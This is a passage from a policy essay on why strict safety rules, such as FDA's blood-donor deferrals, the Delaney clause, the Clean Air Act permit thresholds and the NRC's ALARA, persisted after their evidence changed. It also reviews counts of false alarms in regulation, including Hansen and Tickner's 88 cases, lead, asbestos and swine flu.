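| 12-month blood deferral | Guidance | About 2018, two years of monitoring | Cut to 3 months in 2020 | About 2 years |

These rules were all awkward to change, so they cannot show how long an ordinary statute or guidance document lasts. Within this group, however, legal form does not predict the delay well. The longest delay that has ended was for the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men. That ban had the least legal force of any rule in the table, and FDA could have ended it at any time in its 30 years by publishing a new document.

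Blood centres were also formally free to depart from the ban, but binding regulations require them to tell people with a risk factor for HIV not to donate. A centre that wrote its own rule would have had to convince FDA that the rule met those regulations, and would have taken the blame for any infection that followed.

Because the ban was in a non-binding document, FDA could change it easily, but outsiders had little means of forcing FDA to do so. The groups that wanted Red No. 3 out of food could cite a statute and petition FDA to obey it. A man turned away by a blood centre had no such statute to cite, and he would have struggled to challenge the document in court because it bound nobody.

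The 12-month deferral was in the same kind of document and lasted less than five years. By the time it ended, FDA had its monitoring system, and a pandemic had made blood scarce.

### The Clean Air Act and carbon dioxide

The clearest example of a statutory threshold becoming absurd is in the Clean Air Act. The act requires a company to get a permit before it builds or significantly alters a "major" source of pollution. A major source is one able to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of source. Title V of the act also requires an operating permit at 100 tons a year.

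Congress used the tons of pollution a plant emitted as a proxy for its size. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the construction permits, told the Senate in 1977 that they would not cover houses, farms, hospitals, schools or grocery stores. The proxy worked for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, because a source that emitted 250 tons of it was usually a large industrial plant. It fails for carbon dioxide because any boiler burning fossil fuel emits far more of it, so heating alone can put a hotel or an office block over 250 tons.

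This did not matter until 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases fall within the act's general definition of an air pollutant. EPA found in 2009 that they endanger public health and then set limits for new cars, to apply from January 2011. In EPA's view, once it regulated a pollutant anywhere under the act, that pollutant counted towards the permit thresholds everywhere. A rule about cars would therefore bring in apartment buildings. EPA projected the following:

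| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would also have paid $147 billion for their operating permits, or about $24,000 each. EPA expected ten-year waits for construction permits, which would have stopped building projects across the country.

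EPA's answer was to write a different number. Under its "Tailoring Rule" of 2010, greenhouse gases alone would trigger a permit only at 100,000 tons a year, which is 400 times the general threshold and 1,000 times the lower one. The agency planned to phase this in:

1. From January 2011, plants that needed a construction permit anyway, because of other pollutants, had to control greenhouse gases if they emitted at least 75,000 tons.
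2. From July 2011, any source able to emit 100,000 tons needed a permit.
3. From July 2013, EPA might lower the threshold, though not below 50,000 tons. In 2012 it decided to leave the threshold alone until at least 2016.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the new number by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found it hard to imagine a statutory term less ambiguous than a precise threshold. He wrote that agencies carry out laws and may not change "clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice". EPA also could not simply have ignored small sources, because the act lets private citizens sue polluters, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. An apartment building without a permit would have been at risk even if EPA took no action against it.

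Scalia avoided the absurd result by reinterpreting a different phrase, "any air pollutant." EPA had long read it more narrowly in some parts of the act than in others, so he held that it could not include greenhouse gases in the permit triggers. In his view, EPA should have realized that it had misread the law when it found that it needed to rewrite a clear number.

Both sides agreed that Congress had not meant to cover small buildings. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting on this point, would have placed an unwritten exception elsewhere in the same sentence, reading "any source" to exclude sources too small to regulate sensibly. EPA could then have kept its 100,000-ton threshold. Breyer argued that the 250-ton figure was meant to spare small sources, not a whole class of pollutant. A plant that emits a million tons of carbon dioxide and little else would need a permit on his reading, but not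 on the majority's. Brookings (2014) links his position to a concern that a stricter reading would deprive EPA of flexibility it needed.

Breyer's reading fits Congress's purpose better, but the majority had reason to worry about its consequences. If an agency may raise a threshold 400-fold because the old one has become impractical, a later administration could use the same power to change a threshold that is merely unpopular, and courts would have to decide case by case whether a threshold was impractical or just unpopular.

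The decision did limited practical damage because the Supreme Court let EPA keep requiring greenhouse gas controls at plants that need permits for other pollutants. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, expected it to have little effect on EPA's regulation of these gases. EPA could not adjust the thresholds when the facts changed, but they do not count as rules that outlived their evidence, because the projected surge in permits never came.

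The opinion also shows that an agency has more freedom when Congress leaves a number out. The act does not specify how large an increase in emissions counts as altering a plant, or how much of a pollutant a plant must emit before it has to install the best available controls for it. EPA had filled both gaps with de minimis thresholds for decades, and the Court accepted that it could do so for greenhouse gases if it justified the figure. FDA had lost a very similar argument over cosmetic dyes, where Congress had left no such gap.

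### Softening a statute's words after Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use their independent judgment. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that every statute has one best meaning and that a court has to find it.

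The end of Chevron deference in 2024 makes little difference when a statute sets a plain number. EPA lost in 2014 and FDA lost in 1987, even though courts then deferred more to agencies' readings of statutes. The change matters more for words such as "safe" or "hazardous", which an agency might want to read less strictly as evidence builds up. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in Loper Bright that an agency's reading may be especially useful to a court if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. A reading changed in response to new science meets neither condition.

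Such an agency still has two ways to respond to evidence. Courts continue to defer to agencies on questions of fact, so an agency has a stronger case when it argues that the facts have changed than when it argues that a word means something new. FDA could find that a particular study does not show that a dye causes cancer at all, but it could not decide that "induce cancer" means "induce a significant amount of cancer".

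Congress can also leave the decision to an agency. Roberts accepted that some statutes authorise an agency to define a term, and that others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of his examples is a law that requires companies to report nuclear defects that could create "a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the NRC. Under a statute like that, the agency chooses the threshold, and a court checks that it stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

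### What each legal form protects

The best argument for putting a number in a statute is that an administration under pressure cannot weaken it alone. In the cases about dyes and pesticides, FDA and EPA wanted an exception for what looked like good scientific reasons, and the courts refused. They would also have refused an agency that wanted the exception because a manufacturer had lobbied for it. Judges can enforce the number without deciding which scientists are right. The drawback is that Congress has to act when the number is wrong, and it has not done so for colours.

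A regulation is easier to weaken than a statute, but the agency has to explain the change in public. Even under President Trump's order, the NRC could change its radiation rules only through notice and comment. The NRC planned a proposal for April 2026, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, and published one in July that kept LNT. Kriha and colleagues point out that keeping LNT makes the proposal easier to defend in court, because the NRC had reaffirmed LNT only five years earlier. It proposed to drop ALARA, however, and had to publish its estimate of the savings, which gave critics one of their better arguments. The Energy Department dropped ALARA for its own reactors without a public rulemaking, which exposed it to much less criticism of this kind.

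A regulation's requirements can also end up in other documents, which slows any change. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) advises companies to check for ALARA in their licence conditions, procedures and contracts, and notes that states that regulate radioactive materials may have to revise their own rules.

Guidance is the fastest of the three to update when the evidence changes. In April 2020, FDA used a single guidance document to shorten the blood deferral and to cut the wait after a tattoo or piercing from 12 months to three. But a later administration could just as quickly drop the individual questions that FDA introduced in 2023, with less justification than it would need to repeal a regulation.

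### A duty in the statute and a number in the regulation

Congress often writes a duty into a statute and leaves the number to an agency. In 1996, it set a general safety standard for pesticides and left EPA to decide how much of each pesticide may remain on each food. If a pesticide turns out to be more or less dangerous than EPA thought, the agency can change the limit without going back to Congress. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend the Act's computing threshold.

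The main weakness of this arrangement is instability, as the carbon limits for power plants show. The Clean Air Act tells EPA to base them on the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA decides what that is. It issued one plan in 2015, a narrower one in 2019 and a stricter one in 2024, then repealed most of the 2024 plan in 2026. That plan had required some plants to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), EPA now found that this had not been adequately demonstrated, cost too much and could not be achieved by 2032. Technology did not change enough in two years to explain such a reversal. A company planning a plant to last 40 years can hardly rely on a limit that changes with each administration.

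EPA has since gone further and proposed to conclude that the act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases from power plants. It has also withdrawn its 2009 finding that these gases endanger health. On 5 October 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend that withdrawal while opponents challenge it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

Congress can limit such swings by restricting how the agency may revise the number, as it did when it barred EPA from weakening the protection that drinking-water limits give. This guards against hasty loosening, but it also means that if PFOA turned out to be less harmful than EPA now believes, the agency would have to show that a looser limit protected people equally well.

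## Why these rules were hard to change

The legal steps needed to change these rules don't fully explain why they lasted. The FDA could have ended the lifetime ban on blood donation by publishing a new document, but the ban outlasted the case for it by about 16 years. Congress had to pass a law to exempt pesticides from the Delaney clause, and it did so nine years after the National Research Council's study.

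Their histories suggest six causes:

- absolute wording
- a measuring instrument that changed
- blame for whoever relaxes a rule
- costs spread over people who do not organise
- a belief that responsible officials keep the rule
- exit costs that depend on what others do

All six causes sound plausible as explanations for a rule that lasted. A harder test is whether a cause was stronger where a rule lasted than where a similar rule was changed. With so few cases, this test is better at ruling causes out than at proving them.

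### Absolute wording and better instruments

The Delaney clause applied much the same absolute ban to pesticides in processed food as to colours. Congress released pesticides from it in 1996 but not colours, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The wording did rule out an easier solution than legislation, because courts would not read an exception for trivial risks into the clause. One of those courts had let FDA ignore insignificant traces of acrylonitrile under looser wording. Putting a quantity in the clause would not necessarily have helped, since the Supreme Court held EPA just as firmly to the Clean Air Act's 250 tons. When a rule's wording leaves officials no judgment, the legislature has to fix the problem, and other causes determine how long that takes.

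Better instruments explain why a rule stopped fitting the facts, but not why it stayed in force. Residue limits became stricter as chemical tests became more sensitive, until FDA tied the limits to approved tests. The lifetime deferral stayed in force even after better HIV tests made it unnecessary.

### Drift and vetoes

Policy drift is political scientists' term for the widening gap between a fixed rule and a changing world. Hacker (2004) developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* to explain why Americans had less protection against illness and loss of income even though most social programmes survived. One of his examples is a 1974 law that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and from then on they only had to stop Congress from amending the law to keep the exemption.

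Hacker expects drift where officials have little room to reinterpret a policy and the political system makes formal change hard. Other combinations lead to other kinds of change. Officials may put an old policy to new uses ("conversion"), legislators may add a new policy without removing the old one ("layering"), or they may simply revise it. The safety rules sort roughly as follows:

| | Officials have little room to reinterpret | Officials have a lot of room |
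|---|---|---|
| Formal change is hard | Drift: Delaney clause for colours | Conversion: "no residue" of animal drugs, where FDA chose the test |
| Formal change is easier | Layering: the new pesticide standard of 1996, which left the clause standing | Revision: the lifetime blood deferral |

The scheme fits the food rules well. In Hacker's examples, drift mostly weakened protection, whereas it made the colour rule stricter as scientists identified more carcinogens. This difference doesn't count against the scheme, because *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) includes cases in which drift expanded a programme. But the scheme puts the blood deferral among the rules that should have been easiest to revise.

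Veto-player theory has the same problem. A veto player is a person or body that must agree to any change. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) argues that governments pass fewer significant laws when they contain more parties and those parties are further apart ideologically. *Constraining Ministerial Power*, a study of unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich countries from 1973 to 2000, also found that veto players limited what ministers could change. Both studies tested the theory on legislation in general or on labour policy, where parties have more settled and opposed aims than they do on food dyes.

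Of the theory's two factors, the distance between veto players' positions explains these contrasts better than their number does. The pesticide bill gave farmers and environmental groups each something they wanted, so nobody with a veto had much reason to use it. The number of veto players doesn't explain the contrasts. The blood deferral had only one, FDA, yet it outlasted the case for it by about 16 years, against nine for the pesticide part of the Delaney clause. Pesticides and colours faced the same House, Senate and president in 1996, with opposite results.

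In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that some statutes survive only through legislative inertia, although no majority would pass them today. Judges already revise old precedents that no longer fit the rest of the law. Calabresi proposed letting them do the same with old statutes, or threaten to, while the legislature stayed free to re-enact any statute it still wanted.

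American courts did not adopt Calabresi's idea, and in the dye and pesticide cases they applied the statutes strictly. For pesticides, this strictness arguably led to a better law than his method would have produced. A judge could have excused trivial risks, but could not have added the tenfold safety margin for children or tightened the limits on raw food. For colours, the judges' refusal to excuse trivial risks in 1987 led to no change in the law, so Calabresi's diagnosis looks right in that case.

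### Who paid, and who could trade

Before 1992, the Delaney clause mainly hurt companies with new pesticides and protected the makers of older ones from competition. The 1992 ruling required EPA to cancel established products, so growers and large manufacturers now stood to lose. Congress changed the law four years later, although until then the clause's wording and the number of actors who could block a change had stayed the same.

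This is fairly good evidence that it matters who pays. The evidence isn't clean, because in January 1995 Jamie Whitten, who had discouraged reform, left the House and Republicans took control of Congress. Organisation was also not enough by itself. The cosmetics industry was organised well enough to take its dyes to the Supreme Court, but it got nothing from Congress. It had less at stake than the farmers did and no loose rule of its own to give up in exchange.

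Blood donation fits the theory less well. The patients who might have gone short of blood never organised, as the theory would suggest, but the excluded men did. *Using Basic Ethical Principles to Evaluate Safety Efforts in Transfusion Medicine*, an article that defends the ban, calls their lobbying "well coordinated". People with haemophilia, who had suffered most from infected blood, had also organised, and they pressed for caution.

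### Blame for relaxing a rule

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame for losses than about winning credit for gains. Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, define blame as the perception that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person was responsible for it. By that definition, an infection from a newly eligible donor would bring an official far more blame than an operation postponed for lack of blood. However, the study's statistical tests concern personal scandals of four heads of government, including Bill Clinton, and provide little evidence about regulators.

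*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for the decision. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

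If officials behave the same way, fear of blame should lead them to keep whatever is already in place, whether strict or lax. EPA's treatment of new and old pesticides fits this pattern, as does FDA's 35-year delay over Red No. 3 in food. EPA's lack of good data on old pesticides could instead explain how it treated them, though an agency that feared what the data would show might also be slow to demand them.

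There is direct testimony that past blame shaped later blood safety rules. Official inquiries in Canada, Ireland and the United States criticised regulators for acting late and inadequately, according to *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the “Blood Scandals” 1995–2024*. Britain and the United States later restricted blood donors over variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, before anyone was known to have caught it from a transfusion. Ponte (2006), in *Insights into the Management of Emerging Infections*, interviewed 40 people and read official records to find out why, and found that collective guilt over HIV was a major reason in both countries. The caution was sensible, since the first case linked to a transfusion came to light in December 2003. But guilt did not determine the details of each country's policy. Britain began removing white blood cells from all donated blood and the United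 States did not, because each country's experts focused on different studies.

Fear of blame probably slowed every country, but it doesn't explain the order in which they changed their rules. If a worse scandal made officials more timid, Canada should have been among the last to change. About 2,000 Canadians caught HIV from blood, according to *Gay and bisexual men's views on reforming blood donation policy in Canada*, yet Canada ended its lifetime deferral in 2013, two years before the United States. Britain changed in 2011, although *Revaluing donor and recipient bodies in the globalised blood economy* describes its policymakers as precautionary for the same reason as the Americans.

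Some of the delay also came from honest disagreement. In 2000 an FDA advisory committee voted to keep the lifetime ban by only seven to six. Studies suggested that a shorter deferral would slightly increase the risk of HIV, and one estimated that a one-year deferral would admit only a third of the excluded donors. Results from the countries that moved early were also mixed. Italy and Spain, which asked donors about behaviour, found more HIV in donated blood than other countries did, according to Canadian Blood Services' *Developing more inclusive deferral policies for blood and plasma donors*. Many of the infected donors should have failed the screening questions. Spain's results cast doubt on relying on questions about behaviour, even though Australia's supported a shorter deferral.

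Blame does not always favour the stricter rule, either. When FDA tried to ban saccharin, millions of users knew what they would lose, and Congress intervened to keep it on the market. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, describes how a new Labour government in Britain banned beef on the bone to avoid the blame that had fallen on Conservative ministers who had vouched for beef. The public turned against the ban at once, and people who defied it became "martyrs".

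The general evidence is also mixed. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied how six British systems of risk regulation responded to demands for openness. Only three faced much pressure, and their varied responses only partly fit a theory of blame prevention. Massey, reviewing Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2010), points out that fear of blame is also useful, since it discourages people from bending safety rules and helps keep officials honest.

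### Belief, memory and waiting for others

Central bankers in the 1930s saw the gold parity as a contract that honourable countries kept. Blood services took similar pride in their rule. While Canada's lifetime deferral was still in force, a former vice-president of Canadian Blood Services wrote an article comparing such policies with other risks that blood services already tolerated, and said the policies "can no longer claim the moral high ground". Xtra's *Gay blood ban no longer has ‘moral high ground’* reported it as a startling claim.

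Such beliefs explain events less well when cases are compared than they seem to in hindsight. Britain had worked hard to restore its pre-war parity but left gold early, while France, which had settled for a lower parity, stayed until 1936. The French had recently been through inflation and feared its return. Belief in blood donation could even make it harder to exclude donors. French officials found it difficult to introduce exclusions at all, according to *Success and Failure in Governance* (1999), because turning away whole groups and asking about their sex lives offended political and symbolic values.

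The difficulty of abandoning a rule while others still follow it clearly mattered on the gold standard, which the Scandinavian countries left within days of Britain. But by 1933 so many countries had left that France could no longer say it would be acting alone, and it stayed for three more years. This difficulty therefore explains why no country wanted to leave first much better than it explains why some left last.

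Blood services faced no such penalty for acting alone, yet they followed one another too. Saxton and colleagues note that New Zealand's reforms closely tracked those in Australia, Britain and Canada. A country that changes its rule gives other countries data, and gives their officials a precedent to cite if things go wrong. These two motives for following are hard to separate because they lead to the same behaviour. Food rules show little of this pattern, although California's ban on Red No. 3 made a federal ban cheaper for companies that already had to reformulate.

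### What finally moved each rule

| Change | What prompted it | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain leaves gold, 1931 | Rapid loss of gold | Rising unemployment, but no recoveries elsewhere to copy |
| Congress saves saccharin, 1977 | FDA's proposal to ban it | Tumours in animals, which favoured the ban |
| Congress exempts pesticides, 1996 | Court ruling of 1992 | National Research Council study of 1987 |
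| FDA rewrites "no residue", 2002 | Justice Department opinion | No new finding about safety |
| Blood deferral cut to 12 months, 2015 | Government-commissioned studies | The same studies, and experience abroad |
| Blood deferral cut to 3 months, 2020 | Shortage during the pandemic | Two years of monitoring, and experience abroad |
| Individual questions for blood donors, 2023 | Pilot study and foreign data | The same |
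| FDA bans Red No. 3 in food, 2025 | Petition of 2022 | Tumours in rats that FDA thought irrelevant to people |
| NRC proposes to end ALARA, 2026 | Presidential order | Little new evidence about radiation |

New evidence was seldom enough to change these rules, and some changed without it. The saccharin and Red No. 3 decisions contradicted the responsible agency's interpretation of the science. The National Research Council's study was not acted on for five years, until a court made the existing arrangement impossible. In 2020, FDA already had the data for a three-month deferral, but the shortage gave it a reason to act at once.

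The blood donation decisions of 2015 and 2023 come closest to a change made on evidence alone, but they followed years of lobbying, without which the government might never have commissioned the studies. The 2023 decision came closer than the 2015 one because FDA had paid for a study of the alternative, could see how it worked in Britain and Canada, and had the power to act on the results. Similarly, Japan could reopen evacuated districts as radiation doses fell because it had already stated the dose at which people could return.

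Asking for research was not always enough. In 2008 Canadian Blood Services offered a grant for work on its deferral, but Xtra reported that no scientist had taken it up. The organisation later had more success with a planned evaluation. Canada cut the lifetime deferral to five years in July 2013 on the understanding that safety would be evaluated two years later and further changes then considered. Canadian Blood Services' *report on donor selection criteria* found no harmful effect on HIV rates among donors, on their compliance or on public trust. The share of donors who broke the rule had fallen from 0.67 to 0.44 percent, though no doubt partly because a shorter deferral leaves fewer men in breach. The organisation asked for a one-year deferral, which Canada adopted in 2016.

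## How often strict safety rules prove mistaken

The gold standard, the Delaney clause and the lifetime ban on blood donation are well known because they went wrong. Few people write histories of rules that worked. These cases can therefore show how strict rules fail but not how often, and somebody who knew only these cases might wrongly conclude that most strict rules are mistakes.

### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

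In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about dangers that governments had ignored for too long. The editors had also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013.

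They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Most came from a few authors, and 28 appear in one list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997).

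Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the danger did not exist. They relied on international bodies' reviews if there were any, then on national agencies, and then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
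| Real risk | 28 | DES in beef |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics ignored other dangers of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrite in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were the warning label on saccharin, a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, extra maize planting in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and the FDA's reluctance to approve food irradiation. None was a fixed numerical limit.

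### What the count misses

Four of the 88 complaints, about 5 percent, survived checking, but this is not the share of strict rules that prove mistaken. Estimating that share would require sampling rules without knowing how they turned out, then checking each one against later evidence. Complaints also miss some mistakes. If a rule keeps a harmless product off the market, the people who would have benefited may never hear of the product.

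The 5 percent figure also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If half of them proved harmless, the number of false positives could rise from four to as many as 20. For example, Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms as undecided, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

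Proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A mistaken rule can therefore remain classed as undecided for decades.

It was easier for a case to qualify as a real risk. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the count, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for treating deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. For instance, Cox objected that it took the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real, and that it relied on the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil to conclude that fears about dioxin were justified. He argued that even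 a risk that does not exist could count as real by such criteria.

A count of imaginary dangers leaves out rules that outlived a real one. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm. That damage is a fair answer to the claim that acid rain was imaginary, but it does not show whether the controls were too strict. The lifetime ban on blood donation would also be classed as a response to a real risk, because HIV in donated blood was a real danger.

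Some critics also distrusted the report's sponsor, the European Environment Agency (EEA). In an article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British campaign group, called the report highly political and the 67 percent threshold a subjective judgment. The agency certainly had a position, since its *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same report, blames "vested interests" for much of the opposition to precaution. But Hansen and Tickner published their verdict on every case, so readers can check them. The Scientific Alliance misread the list when it complained that the MMR vaccine was among the undecided cases. The people who compiled the original lists of scares also had strong opinions.

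### Other ways of counting

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports a much higher rate of error. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged the warnings in 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, and found 18 valid and 13 not. An earlier researcher had chosen the cases because they were controversial, so the sample is less biased towards mistakes than a list of complaints. But Mazur counted warnings, and many warnings never lead to a rule. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at scientific institutions were more likely to be true than those from government officials or campaign groups.

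*Listing Occupational Carcinogens* (2004) traced the cancer classifications of 168 substances and found "rather few instances" in which experts had later downgraded one. However, it started from substances still on the list in 2003, so it could easily have missed any that experts had cleared completely. One of the downgraded substances was acrylonitrile, the chemical in Monsanto's bottles, which IARC had moved from a probable cause of cancer to a possible one. In 2024 IARC reclassified it as a definite cause of cancer in people. A regulator who had relaxed a limit after the downgrade would have had to tighten it again.

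Mistaken bans are hard to count, as drug withdrawals show. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence for 72 percent of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013 consisted of anecdotal reports. Many of these withdrawals may still have been right. But once a drug is off the market, few new patients take it and there is little reason to pay for a trial, so a mistaken withdrawal may never be discovered.

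No later count seems to be as broad as the 2013 review. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* offers a partial explanation: governments give little attention and less money to checking what their regulations achieved, even where their own guidelines require it.

### Lead and asbestos

There is much better evidence of rules that came too late. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and within two years several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. In 1926, a committee appointed by the surgeon general nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban. The government began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average American's blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years,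 so the phase-out does not explain the whole fall.

In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) cites an estimate that lead from all sources still causes 5.5 million premature deaths a year. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers model heart disease, but even earlier studies put the toll at around 900,000.

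Asbestos took even longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) notes that people long regarded the law behind the ban, the Toxic Substances Control Act, as a dead letter. EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States until 2024.

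Meanwhile, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, kept tightening its limit on asbestos in the air:

| Year | Limit (fibres per cubic centimetre) | Estimated cancer deaths per 1,000 workers exposed at the limit for a whole career |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 12 | – |
| 1972 | 5 | – |
| 1976 | 2 | 64 |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 1994 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

OSHA's workplace limit for asbestos fell by a factor of 120 between 1971 and 1994. Even the 1994 limit leaves a risk 3,400 times the one in a million that EPA called negligible for pesticides. OSHA stopped there partly because laboratories could not reliably measure much lower concentrations.

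A fixed limit can therefore go out of date by being too weak. For ten years, the law allowed employers to expose workers to a concentration that OSHA later estimated would kill about one in 16 of them over a career. Procedures that make a limit hard to relax also make it hard to tighten, unless lawmakers set different rules for each, as Congress did for drinking water.

### How the costs of the two errors differ

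Lifting a mistaken ban usually ends most of the harm. Manufacturers can use a dye again, and a man turned away by a blood centre can donate later. But a lax rule can allow irreversible harm. Britain banned its last legal type of asbestos in 1999, yet mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears decades after asbestos exposure, was still killing over 2,000 people a year there two decades later.

The two errors also harm different people. The EEA's 2001 volume describes the costs of prevention as tangible and "clearly allocated", and the costs of inaction as less clearly distributed. This is often true for industry, since a company knows what a ban costs it. But strict rules also place small burdens on many people, such as patients who wait longer for blood or shoppers who pay slightly more for food. Mazur adds that after a false alarm people may not believe regulators about the next danger,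 a harm that is harder to reverse.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a good system of protection can produce many false alarms. He was writing about the body's defences, such as pain and fever, but the same reasoning applies to rules. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the net loss from having no rule if it is real, and *C* the cost of the rule if it is not. A rule is worth adopting when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

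p > C / (C + H).

If missing a real danger does 20 times as much harm as adopting a needless rule, a regulator should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A rule adopted just above that threshold has about a 95 percent chance of being unnecessary, but adopting it is still the right decision.

A very low rate of false alarms is not necessarily a good sign, because it may mean that regulators wait until they are almost certain before acting. Hansen and Tickner suspect that agencies have concentrated on avoiding needless rules, partly because industry can challenge those rules in court, and have missed more real dangers as a result.

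### When caution does the harm

The smoke detector argument works only if responding to an alarm does little harm, but precaution can also kill. The evacuation of Fukushima's nursing homes killed people, and EPA's refusal to approve weakly carcinogenic pesticides kept more dangerous ones in use. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that regulators' caution causes deaths through forgone benefits, which are much harder to measure than a drug's side effects.

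The swine flu campaign is unusual in having a recorded death toll. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. By the time it suspended the campaign in December, the government had vaccinated about 40 million people and received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

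Ford's decision was defensible, since flu pandemics had killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968. But one of the government's advisers had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and the advisory committee never properly discussed this. Some officials reasonably worried that people would die while the vaccine was being delivered, but the virus did not return, so waiting would not have caused any such deaths.

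Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, is a safety measure that regulators held back. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s, by which time reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat. The Department of Agriculture later estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, only about 1 percent of a high estimate of what food poisoning then cost the country. Many shoppers also refused to buy irradiated food, and better hygiene could prevent some of the same infections.

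Hansen, Krauss and Tickner (2008) reply in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* that such side effects are a reason to make precautionary decisions more carefully, not to stop making them. This is persuasive where officials can weigh one risk against another, but the Delaney clause did not allow that, and courts twice stopped officials from doing it.

### Early rules and permanent rules

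The 2013 review is good evidence that regulators seldom act against dangers that later prove imaginary, at least among the cases critics complain about most. It therefore weakens the argument that governments should wait for proof before adopting a strict rule. It provides much less evidence about how long such a rule should last, because all four false positives were decisions that officials could reverse without admitting they had broken a promise.

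Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives do less harm partly because people can catch over-regulation quickly. People caught the swine flu mistake within a year, but the lifetime ban on blood donation and the Delaney clause for colours lasted far longer.

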